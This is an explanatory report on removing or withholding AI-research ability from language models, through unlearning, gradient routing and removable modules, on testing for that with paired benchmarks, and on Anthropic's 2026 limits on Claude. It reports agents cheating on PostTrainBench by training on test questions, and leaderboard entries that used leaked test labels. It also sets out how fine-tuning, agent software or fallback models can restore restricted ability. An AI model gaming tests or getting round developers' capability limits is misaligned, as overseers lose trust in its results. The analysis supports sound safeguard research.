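Glarou and Jaggi's result appears to be the most durable of the 2026 unlearning results. They interleaved gradient ascent with pretraining, so that recovering the removed knowledge took about 20 times the resources. Because the method works during pretraining, a developer can't apply it to a finished model. Progress since MUDMAN has come mostly from changing how the model is originally trained.

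### Rebuilding an ability from harmless knowledge

Even complete removal may not be enough. Barez and colleagues argue that a model can rebuild a dangerous ability by combining harmless knowledge it has kept. In their example, a developer removes a particular chemical synthesis, and the model uses general chemistry to find another route that starts from different materials. They think unlearning is much better suited to privacy, where the target is an identifiable piece of data, such as somebody's home address, that a model can't deduce from general knowledge.

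Machine learning is close to the worst case for this argument. Training a neural network means adjusting numbers to reduce an error, and the rule for adjusting them follows from calculus. Statistics explains why a model needs testing on unseen data and why a small difference between two runs may be chance. Finding the slow step in a training script is ordinary programming. A developer wants the model to keep all three subjects, and with them a model that had lost all knowledge of neural networks could in principle write a basic training program.

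How much further it could get depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. Some of the field's knowledge is empirical, such as which learning rates keep a very large model stable, how much text a model of a given size should be trained on, and which promising ideas don't work. Researchers learned these things from experiments, many of them expensive, and could not have worked them out through mathematics alone. A model without this knowledge would have to rerun the experiments or get the results from someone who had them. Removing it could therefore slow an outsider with one GPU considerably, but it would slow an AI company much less, because the company's staff already know the results and can type them into the prompt.

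The same argument applies to filtering. When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues presented their work on separable modules on the forum LessWrong, commenters discussed whether such methods stay useful once a model can work out what it is missing. One commenter noted how much computation this could take, since a model might need to read millions of tokens of virology to make up for a missing module. That is a real obstacle for somebody asking a few questions, but a smaller one for a research agent that runs for days.

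### Training the knowledge into parts that can be deleted

Unlearning is difficult partly because ordinary training spreads knowledge of a subject through the whole network. Each passage produces a gradient that adjusts all the weights. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to prevent this spread. The developer labels the passages on the unwanted subject, lets them adjust only a chosen part of the network, and deletes that part after training. Cloud and colleagues tested the method on language models of up to about 0.7 billion parameters.

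Shilov and colleagues refined the method. In each block of their Wikipedia model, they reserved for biology one of the 32 attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that then process each token separately. Biology articles passed through the whole network, but during training they set the gradient to zero for every weight outside the reserved part. For a sample of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. They trained the whole network on the remaining articles as usual.

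At any given level of general knowledge, the resulting model had less knowledge of biology (a higher loss) than either filtered model. The method made training on general knowledge about 5% to 6% less efficient. It did less harm to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, because the model was still trained on all the articles on medicine and chemistry. Its loss on those subjects fell between the losses of the two filtered models.

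The main advantage of gradient routing over filtering is that it still works when some of the relevant data is missed. A model learns as much from a passage that a filter misses as it would have with no filter. With gradient routing, the part of the model reserved for a subject soon specialises in it, and training on unlabelled passages about that subject then mostly adjusts that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the reserved part was deleted, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage rate stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower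 in larger models.

In the hypothetical filtering example earlier, a classifier missed 2.5 billion tokens of machine learning text. At these leakage rates, the model would learn only as much from that text as it would from 12.5 to 50 million tokens. But an unlabelled training script might adjust the general part of the network far more than a Spanish story did, because the script looks much like any other Python program, while Spanish is easy to tell apart from English.

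### Modules for several subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models of up to 5 billion parameters, the largest anyone in this line of work has pretrained. They add a small module for each restricted subject to every layer. The output of the layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

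where $E_1$ is the core, which is always on, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if a module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model reads virology, the core and the virology module both process the text. The module always learns from it, and the core learns from it only some of the time. When the model reads general text, the core learns, and occasionally a random module is on as well, so that the core gets used to working with or without one.

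This is why a single training run can produce a version with the ability and a version without it. The developer keeps the module in one copy and deletes it from the other. The general weights are the same in both, and training has prepared them to work with or without the module. With four modules, Roland and colleagues can make 16 combinations from one run, whereas filtering would require a separate run for each. If a model costs $100 million to train, making two versions would cost about $200 million with filtering and perhaps $106 million with a removable module, based on the overhead that Shilov and colleagues measured.

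Roland and colleagues compared several methods on a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with four of the 48 story topics as the restricted subjects. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 0.77 means that the model predicts a topic as well as the ordinary model did 77% of the way through training. For one method, LoRA, they trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each restricted topic.

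| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA add-ons | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Modules came very close to filtering on every measure, while fine-tuning almost completely undid MaxEnt. However, 0.77 is a small loss, and filtering did no better. Stories about aliens share most of their words and grammar with other stories, so a model that has never read one can still predict them fairly well. Machine learning code similarly overlaps with ordinary code, so filtering it out or confining it to a module might reduce a model's ability just as little.

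The 800-million-parameter models provide a more realistic test. The general data was web text, code and scientific papers, and the restricted subjects were virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and Lisp. Removing a module again worked about as well as filtering and left general performance almost unchanged. Lisp stood in for a company's private codebase, and removing it is the closest experiment so far to removing one kind of programming while keeping the rest. But Lisp is easier to separate than machine learning code, which is mostly in Python, because Lisp looks very different from other languages. The general data also included a broad sample of arXiv papers, so the core could presumably still learn about machine learning.

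When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data, the modules did much better than filtering or LoRA. The score on removed subjects, where lower is better, was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with either alternative. This matters for removing machine learning knowledge because much of the relevant text is hard to label.

Removal also became more effective, relative to an ordinary model, as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. For AI research, the absolute level of ability matters, because a developer that wants to prevent its model from building a successor needs the remaining ability to be low, no matter how much removing the module reduced it.

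The evidence has other gaps. The fine-tuning attack on the larger models used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover more. They measured prediction loss, not task performance. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not used the method in its production models as of July 2026.

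*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that gives each source of text its own combination of neurons from a shared pool, and the developer can later switch that combination off. This could suit machine learning in particular, because much of the field's most specialised material is in a few repositories and arXiv categories. A developer could treat each of these as a source and decide after training which to remove. However, a technique that several papers repeat could still end up in the shared part of the network.

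*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to reinforcement learning. The method freezes the original model and adds two small adapters to each layer, one to keep and one to delete. The adapters amount to only about 0.4% of the largest model's 32 billion parameters. The method is meant to remove unwanted behaviours learned during training, not knowledge or skill. If it also worked for skills, a developer could let a model practise machine learning engineering, confine the benefit to one adapter, and leave that adapter out of the public version, but nobody seems to have tried this.

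### When to choose each method over filtering

Unlearning is the natural choice when the model already exists and the developer can't afford to train another, or when a test shows that a filter missed something. It takes very little compute compared with pretraining. Its main weakness is that fine-tuning quickly reverses it, but this matters less if users can reach the model only through the developer's servers and can't fine-tune it. It is a poor substitute for filtering when the weights are published. Maiwald and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore what such methods suppress. Filtering also did better in Rathi and Radford's comparison, though only slightly when they filtered whole documents.

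Confining the subject to a module makes more sense when the developer wants versions both with and without the ability, or when it can't label the data well. Both are true of machine learning, since AI companies want research assistants for their own staff and the boundary of the subject is unclear. The developer has to commit to the method before pretraining, accept a more complicated training process and rely on results from models far smaller than its own. A developer that already has a filtered model can get a second version more simply by training a LoRA add-on with the missing material. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that knowledge added after pretraining may not work as well as knowledge learned during it, but in Roland and colleagues' larger models the add-ons did about as well as the modules.

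Filtering remains the better choice for a developer that wants no version of the model to have the ability. A module for AI research exists from the first day of training, and the developer can reattach a saved copy without any further training. A developer that filtered the data must at least run the training again to give a model the ability.

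## Testing what research ability remains and what general ability is lost

To find out whether filtering data, leaving out tasks or unlearning a subject has made a model worse at AI research, a developer has to compare it with one trained without these measures. The comparison has to cover both research and the abilities the developer wanted to keep.

### A paired test

The simplest fair comparison is a smaller version of the filtering experiment proposed earlier, with two models instead of four. The developer trains both models the same way, except that for one it replaces the withheld text or practice with something similar. Both models then attempt the same tasks in AI research, general coding, mathematics and sciences that have little to do with machine learning, such as chemistry. For unlearning, the developer can keep a copy of the model from before the treatment and use it as one of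 the two.

Testing the filtered model on chemistry is a useful check. If the model is also worse at chemistry, then either its training run went badly or the filter removed good technical writing in general. That problem probably also caused part of the fall in research ability.

The result for research can be written as a percentage:

$$\text{suppression} = \frac{R_u - R_f}{R_u - R_0}$$

Here $R_u$ is the unfiltered model's score, $R_f$ is the filtered model's score, and $R_0$ is the score of a system with no research ability. A result of 100% means the filtered model does no better than that system, and 0% means it scores the same as the unfiltered model. The same calculation on coding or mathematics scores gives the collateral loss. Subtracting $R_0$ is like subtracting the score expected from guessing on a multiple-choice exam. It matters because $R_0$ is well above zero on some research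 benchmarks.

The developer should decide before the test what would count as success. A reasonable standard might be that research ability stays at least 50% suppressed after a serious attempt to restore it, while coding and mathematics fall by no more than 3%. These figures are arbitrary, but without set thresholds the developer could present almost any result as a partial success. For example, if research and coding ability fell by similar amounts, the developer would have made a generally worse model, which it could have done more cheaply by training a smaller one.

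### What the research benchmarks measure

No existing benchmark covers the whole of AI research, and the four best-known ones test quite different parts of it.

MLE-bench, the collection of 75 past Kaggle competitions, mostly tests ordinary uses of machine learning, such as recognising whale calls or predicting taxi fares. A filtered model's score should therefore hold steady if the developer withheld only research on large models and wanted to keep routine data science, but fall if the developer withheld every use of machine learning. In both cases, the unfiltered model may have read published solutions to these competitions. Some of the gap between the two models could then reflect memory rather than skill, so the test should include competitions that neither model can have seen.

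Medals are also a poor measure for comparing two similar models. *MLE-World* (2026) gives the example of a competition to spot cacti in aerial photographs, in which 150 human teams scored perfectly, so a program that scores 0.99996 out of 1 wins no medal. In the paper's experiments, one agent won twice as many gold medals as another but ranked about 10 percentile points lower on average. The average rank against human competitors is better for a paired test because it also reflects progress on tasks where neither model comes close to a medal.

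Some competitions have faults that could completely hide a difference in ability between the two models. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository lists several whose files leak the answers. One is the pizza-request competition that Jiang and colleagues' model failed to learn on its own, where a single field in the data reveals which requests succeeded. If both models find the leak, they get the same perfect score.

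RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, is closer to the work of an AI company. It has seven open-ended tasks, including speeding up a GPU program and working out how a model's performance depends on its size. METR had 61 experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each, and set the scale so that the starting program scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. With two hours per attempt, the best AI agents of the time scored about four times as high as the experts, but the experts gained more from extra time and were ahead at eight hours. A short time limit can therefore overstate the ability of a model that works quickly but improves little with more time. With only seven tasks, bad luck on one can change the average a lot.

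In PaperBench (OpenAI, 2025), an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch and is graded on 8,316 small requirements. The agent receives the paper, so the benchmark tests whether a filtered model can turn a written description into working experiments, not whether it already knows the method.

### How PostTrainBench works

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most useful of the four for this purpose, because the task is to improve a language model. An agent gets one of four small base models, a target test, a single GPU and 10 hours. A base model has only been pretrained, and it often fails because it doesn't answer in the required form. The agent has to find data, write the training program and hand in an improved model. The seven target tests cover competition mathematics, school mathematics, science, programming, calling software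 functions, creative writing and health advice. A full evaluation pairs each model with each test, which makes 28 separate projects.

The overall score is a weighted average in which test $i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

before rescaling so that the weights add up to 1. Here $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the average score of the base models and $s_i^{\text{instruct}}$ that of the official versions, which professional teams trained to follow instructions. Tests on which those teams made little progress count for more. On competition mathematics the official models gained 27.5 points and on function calling 83.5, so a point in mathematics is worth about three times as much.

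One published run shows what the work involves. Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a 4-billion-parameter model at programming. It searched the web for a dataset, wrote a training script and added a filter to keep test questions out of the data. The first training run hit a time limit after almost six hours. The agent cut the dataset to about a tenth of its size and tried again, but the trained model wouldn't load because a file was missing. After another round of training, the model solved 37.3% of the test problems, up from none. The project took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

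Much of this is ordinary debugging, which a filtered model should still be able to do. Choosing a suitable dataset and training method takes only a little more specialised knowledge. Rank and colleagues found that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers. They think this is easy for agents because descriptions of it are common on the internet, and hence in pretraining data. If they are right, a filter that removed research papers but left tutorials would do little to lower scores at this level.

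They also expect scores of up to about 30% to be relatively easy to reach, since an agent can get there by teaching the base model to follow instructions and format its answers. Showing the base models a few worked examples, without any training, raises their average score from 7.5% to 18.1%. A fall from 25% to 15% would therefore be weak evidence of whether a model can contribute to frontier research. Going well beyond 30% probably takes reinforcement learning, learning from stronger models or new methods, so a fall from 45% to 30% would be more interesting.

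Filtering could also change a model's score by changing how often it cheats, even if its research ability stays the same. Another model inspects each run, and a run that trained on test questions or submitted somebody else's model gets the base model's score. Claude Opus 4.6 was flagged 12 times in 84 runs, more than any other agent, although it also had the highest overall score. The developer should report scores with and without the flagged runs.

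None of the four benchmarks tests whether a model can choose a worthwhile research question or keep a training run going across thousands of chips. A developer that relied on public benchmarks could therefore miss two of the abilities it would most want to suppress.

### Current scores

*MLE-Bench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of the same name, reports that the best system at launch in 2024 won medals in 16.9% of competitions. By February 2026, the top score on OpenAI's leaderboard was 61.3%, excluding two higher entries (62.7% and 77.8%) whose makers acknowledged using leaked test labels. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.7% with the standard 24 hours and 76.0% with 48 hours. Scores have clearly risen, but these figures come from different hardware and procedures. For that reason, *Praxist* (2026) compares only systems that ran on the same machines with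 the same grader, and a paired test should do the same.

The figures for RE-Bench and PaperBench are harder to update. Intology (2025), a startup that builds research agents, claimed that its own system, Locus, had outperformed human experts on RE-Bench with the same resources. The best agent at PaperBench's launch scored 21.0%, but it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so its score is weak evidence of how models in late 2026 would perform.

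PostTrainBench has the best record of recent progress. Rank and colleagues measured the earlier scores. The later ones are Intology's results, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter. In *Import AI 468*, Clark writes that Intology said the benchmark's creators had verified its results and checked them for cheating.

| System | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, untrained | 7.5% | Rank and colleagues |
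| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% | Clark |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% | Clark |
| Claude Opus 5 in Locus | 44.7% | Clark |
| Official instruction-tuned models | 51.1% | Rank and colleagues |

Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so the best score more than quadrupled in about a year. The two halves of the table are not perfectly comparable, because Clark refers to version 1.1 of the benchmark and the earlier scores come from the original paper. The official models also have to do well on a wide range of tasks, whereas an agent trains a separate model for each test, so matching 51.1% would not mean that an agent could replace the teams behind the official models.

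A paired test that reported only the average score could miss a large loss in one kind of research skill. By the weights above, function calling accounts for more than a third of Opus 4.6's improvement over the base models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results for one of the four base models, with average scores of 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 30.3% for Kimi K3. Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 have nearly the same average, but the model that Opus 4.8 trained scored 47% on function calling and the one that Kimi K3 trained scored zero. Kimi K3's model made up the difference in school mathematics and programming.

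*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through them. It is unclear whether this also happened on PostTrainBench, so Fable 5's score there calls for further caution. A developer testing withholding would first need to switch off refusals and classifiers in both models, because a low score could otherwise result from blocking, where the model declines the work, rather than from withholding.

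### How closely research ability follows general ability

One argument against withholding is that research scores rise and fall with scores on other abilities. If a model that is good at coding and mathematics is always good at research, there may be no separate research ability to remove.

Models that score well on one standard benchmark tend to score well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the results of dozens of public models and found that a single factor accounted for roughly 80% of the variation between them. The benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning and programming but not research. Research scores broadly follow the same pattern. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 146.9 and GPT-5.4 scores 156.2. On PostTrainBench,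 a research benchmark, they scored 9.9% and 20.2%, with slightly different settings.

The link is not especially tight, though. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on PostTrainBench than its predecessor GPT-5.2, which scored 21.4%. Rank and colleagues also found that GLM-4.7, MiniMax M2.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking hardly improved the base models, despite doing well on other benchmarks. All three ran in OpenCode, general-purpose agent software that lowered some other models' scores, so the software may partly explain their poor results. Still, a model with strong general ability can evidently achieve almost nothing at this kind of research.

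Even a perfect correlation would not predict what a filtered model would do. Suppose that a research score $R$ depends on general ability $g$ and on specialised knowledge of machine learning $k$:

$$R = ag + bk$$

Every ordinary model trains on much the same internet, so models with more general ability also know more about machine learning. In the extreme case, $k = cg$ for all of them, and so

$$R = (a + bc)g$$

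The data then determine only the sum $a + bc$. A filtered model has a $k$ close to zero and scores about $ag$, so predicting its score requires knowing $a$ separately. For an ordinary model that scores 30, the same perfect correlation is consistent with a filtered version scoring 27, if general ability supplies nine tenths of the ordinary model's score, or 6, if it supplies a fifth.

Separating $g$ from $k$ requires models in which the usual link between them is broken. Comparing models whose makers happened to include different amounts of machine learning text would help a little, but companies rarely describe their training data in enough detail. The paired test breaks the link on purpose, so no amount of data on ordinary models can replace it.

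### What losing code could do to reasoning

The other half of the test measures what the model loses by accident. There is direct evidence on one worry, that withholding machine learning material could weaken the model's reasoning. That material includes a lot of code, and developers have long suspected that code teaches models to reason.

Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on data with and without code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and world knowledge by up to 4.2%, in relative terms. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, found that a larger share of code helped with mathematics and tasks with structured output, but could harm tasks involving grammar or factual knowledge. The two papers' findings on factual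 knowledge differ, perhaps because code can crowd out the text that contains facts.

These experiments changed the amount of code far more than a machine learning filter would. If the benefit were proportional to the amount of code, removing a tenth of it would reduce reasoning ability by less than 1%. The loss could be larger, because good training scripts are long programs that solve a numerical problem in several steps, and they could improve reasoning more than an average file does. It could also be smaller, because a model already trained on billions of lines of code may gain very little from the last tenth. A small loss is most likely, so the test needs enough reasoning questions to detect one.

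The choice of replacement text matters for the same reason. If a developer replaced machine learning code with web pages, the training data would contain less code overall, and any decline in the model's reasoning could come from that alone. The developer should replace code with other code, and mathematical writing with other mathematical writing.

### Whether a model can rediscover what is missing

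A filtered model might work out some of the missing knowledge. Models trained only on text from before a certain date offer an indirect test. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model released in 2026, only on English text from before 1931. They showed it a few short programs in Python, a language that appeared sixty years later, and asked it to write new ones. It did far worse than a similar model trained on modern text. Its correct answers were mostly one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one, it turned a function that encodes a simple cipher into one that decodes it by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. Performance improved slowly as the models got larger.

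The result is mildly encouraging for withholding, since a few examples were far from enough to replace a missing subject. But talkie lacked almost everything related to programming. A model without machine learning papers could still use calculus, statistics, Python and GPUs, so it would have much less to learn. It could also run experiments and learn from the results, while talkie could learn only from its prompt.

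A model with a later cut-off date would give a closer comparison. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, dates from 2017. Researchers could train a model on text up to 2016, give it a GPU and a slow language model from that period, and see whether it found any of the improvements people made afterwards. They would have to allow for everything else the model had missed, including newer programming libraries. The older literature already covers neural networks in detail, so the test would show whether a model can extend the field, not whether it can rediscover all of it.

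### Restoring the ability on purpose

A low score on a test answered from memory shows only that the model lacks the research ability at that moment. Anyone who wants the ability will try to restore it, so the developer has to repeat the test under the conditions such a person could create.

The easiest condition to set up is giving the model the missing papers, since a relevant abstract in the prompt was enough to bring the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* almost level with the unfiltered one. PostTrainBench already allows web searches, so its ordinary results are open-book. To test what the model knows from memory, the developer would have to block internet access.

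Even that leaves some machine learning text available, because the agent needs software libraries to train anything. Rank and colleagues' agents mostly used standard training libraries from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The libraries' source code is installed on the machine, so an agent can read it to see how a training loop works. Without the libraries, the task would be much harder for both models and would no longer resemble real work. A fully closed-book test may therefore be impossible for machine learning engineering, though one is possible for virology.

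Better software around the model can matter as much as a better model. On MLE-bench, GPT-4o won medals in 1.6% of competitions with one agent program, 4.9% with a second and 8.6% with a third. The October 2025 version of another program, Famou-Agent, scored 43.6%, and the December version scored 59.6% with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the same 24 hours. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own software but 7.7% in OpenCode, which is almost exactly what the base models score without further training. If this had been a filtered model, a developer that tested it only in OpenCode would have concluded that filtering had removed all of its research ability.

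Intology's result with Opus 5 is a similar warning. Clark reports that the Locus software raised the model's score from 34.1% to 44.7% without changing its weights, and he argues that people regularly underestimate current systems because they test them with ordinary software. With more than 4,000 hours of GPU time, Locus also produced models that together outperformed the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the four base models. A filtered model could gain more from such software than an ordinary one if the software supplies the knowledge and working habits that the filter removed.

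Pro² Agent shows how software can do this. It keeps a list of problems that may be limiting performance, along with possible solutions and a belief score between 0 and 1 for each. The software finds many of the solutions by searching the research literature. To choose the next experiment, it calculates

$$\text{priority} = \frac{b}{N + 1}$$

where $b$ is the belief score and $N$ the number of times the agent has already worked on that problem. A solution with a belief of 0.8 gets a priority of only 0.2 after three attempts at the problem, so an untried solution to a different problem with a belief of 0.5 goes first. Each experiment changes one thing at a time where possible. If the result reaches a target set in advance, the agent keeps the change and raises the belief score, and if it doesn't, the agent discards the change and lowers the score.

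This is close to what a supervisor teaches a new research student. Chen, Peng and colleagues report that on difficult tasks the agent reached medal-level results within five rounds of experiments, while an earlier system typically tried more than 70 versions of its program. On PostTrainBench, the agent did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's software, although it used Gemini 3.5 Flash to write the code and Gemini 3.1 Pro to supervise. Part of what Fist and Khan call research taste is apparently simple enough to write into a program, and withholding that part from the model does little good if the program is freely available.

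Notes from earlier attempts can have a similar effect. In *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), an agent with no saved notes won medals in 40.9% of the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions on a single pass. After a series of runs in which it saved what it had learned as reusable skills, it won medals in 77.3%. A filtered model could build its own collection of skills or start with one written by an unfiltered model.

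An agent can also use extra time to make up for missing knowledge, by trying several methods when it doesn't know which one works. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes an agent that had won medals in 35 of the 75 competitions after four hours and in 54 by the end, counting each competition where at least one run won a medal. A developer that stopped the test at four hours might find a large gap between its two models that would have mostly closed if the test had continued. Running both models at several time limits would show whether the filtered model is incapable or only slow.

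Fine-tuning is an even harder test, and it applies whenever somebody else holds the weights. The developer should fine-tune separate copies on the withheld papers, on ordinary code, and on transcripts of research by a stronger model, and record how the score changes with the amount of training. The transcripts deserve the most attention because they contain decisions as well as facts. Zhou and colleagues' Qwen3 models gained little from transcripts of Kaggle competitions, but other researchers are now building datasets to teach models research skills. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates many post-training tasks, collects agents' attempts at them, and trains a model on those attempts. If such datasets become public, overcoming the filtering could require only a download and a short training run.

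### A worked example

The following scores are invented. An unfiltered model scores 30 on a research benchmark, and its filtered twin scores 12. With the withheld papers and a search tool, the filtered model scores 22. After fine-tuning on the papers and on a stronger model's transcripts, it scores 28. Suppression is then as follows, first with $R_0$ set to zero and then with the 7.5 that untrained base models score on PostTrainBench:

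| Filtered model | Score | Suppression, $R_0 = 0$ | Suppression, $R_0 = 7.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 12 | 60% | 80% |
| With papers supplied | 22 | 27% | 36% |
| After fine-tuning | 28 | 7% | 9% |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had removed 60% or even 80% of the model's research ability, even though an outsider with the weights could recover nearly all of it. Which row applies depends on what people can do with the model. If they can reach it only through the developer's servers and can't fine-tune it, the figure is 27%, or 36% with the higher baseline. If the weights are published, or if the developer is trying to restrain itself, the figure is 7%, or 9% with the higher baseline.

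The table assumes that the unfiltered model stays at 30, which makes the recovery look more complete. Papers and fine-tuning would probably help that model too, so it should get the same help. If fine-tuning raised it to 34, the filtered model's 28 would represent suppression of 18% with $R_0$ at zero, rather than 7%. The 18% is the disadvantage that remains when both models get the same help, while the 7% is how far the attacker still is from the original model.

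Random variation matters as well. Rank and colleagues ran their leading agents three times each, and GPT-5.2's overall score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs. With three runs per model and that much variation, the standard error of the difference between two models is

$$2.4 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 2.0$$

The 18-point gap from memory is about nine times the error, which is too large for the error to explain. The final gap of 2 points is about the same size as the error, so the true suppression after fine-tuning could easily be zero. Reducing the error to 1 point would take about 12 runs of each model. At up to $840 in GPU time per run, this would cost up to about $20,000, not counting the cost of running the models. These runs would cover only one pair of models. Training a second pair from a different random start would show how much of the gap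 came from chance in pretraining.

Suppose, finally, that the filtered model scores 67 on coding and the unfiltered model scores 70, a loss of about 4% if the baseline is zero. For a developer serving the model on its own machines, a 27% reduction in research ability might be worth that loss. After fine-tuning, the same 4% loss comes with a reduction in research ability of about 7%, which may not be a real difference.

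## Who withholds the ability, from whom, and how it is enforced

No developer appears to have announced that it withheld machine learning research from a model's training. The closest measure in use is a set of limits that Anthropic placed on its Claude models in 2026 to keep customers from using them to build their own frontier models. The limits block requests and leave the ability in the weights. But withholding the ability in training would raise much the same arguments about who loses it, who keeps it and who can check.

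### Anthropic's limits on Claude

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model's safety document, *System Card* (2026), gives three examples of the work Anthropic restricts: building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure for distributed training, and designing machine learning chips. Anthropic says its classifiers "narrowly target frontier LLM development" and should not affect most AI research. Apart from chip design, these examples are close to the narrow list of material described earlier.

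At launch, users had no way to tell when the limit applied. Willison copied the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, but Anthropic would make the answer worse by one of three methods. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's activations while it runs, to push its processing in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on, like the LoRA add-ons in Roland and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Very few organisations build frontier models, so these small figures don't show that the limit was weak.

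Like RMU, steering disrupts a model's activations, but RMU writes the disruption into the weights, while Anthropic applied its changes only as the model ran and could switch them off. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which it tracked because the model seemed distressed by them. It says the version it launched caused no increase in apparent distress. The failures are a small piece of evidence that suppressing research ability can damage reasoning, but Anthropic gives no scores, and disrupting a model that knows a subject is different from never teaching it the subject.

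Anthropic soon reversed course, apologising the day after the launch and revising the system card on 11 June. In Claude's apps, a flagged request now goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user sees a notice. Companies that connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to have the older model answer instead.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for first choosing a hidden limit. The company said that users can probe a visible limit to find out what gets past it, so making it robust takes time, while a hidden limit can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that when Anthropic gave up the hidden limit, it warned that users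 might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The system card gives some idea of how much blocking reduces performance on ordinary work. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but with some of the safeguards lifted. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard handed the rest of the task to Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro, another coding test, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. These results reflect all of Fable 5's safeguards combined, and those for cybersecurity probably caused most of the loss. Still, the 3.7-point loss on Terminal-Bench is similar in size to the collateral loss in the invented filtering example earlier. Anthropic can reduce its loss by adjusting a classifier, whereas a developer that filtered out too much data would have to train the model again.

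*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks, though not AI research tasks, out of the training of its next large model, Claude Opus 5, released in July. Anthropic also uses a probe that checks the model's activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which evaluates the exchange. The company evidently expected Opus 5 to be capable enough at hacking to need this safeguard even without training on those tasks, which fits the earlier finding that models gain skills from tasks that weren't chosen to teach them.

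In September the company extended the limit on model development to Claude Opus 5.5. iXBT's *Anthropic запретила Opus 5.5 помогать в разработке LLM*, a Russian news report, gives the example of writing kernels (low-level programs that run on a chip) for certain machine learning accelerators. Restricted requests are switched to Opus 5, which has no such limit, and users who turn off this switching get a refusal instead.

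The fallback model, Opus 5, is also good at research. With Intology's software, it scored slightly higher on PostTrainBench than Fable 5 did without it. A customer who writes good software around the fallback model could therefore recover much of the research ability that the limit removes.

### The dispute over the limits

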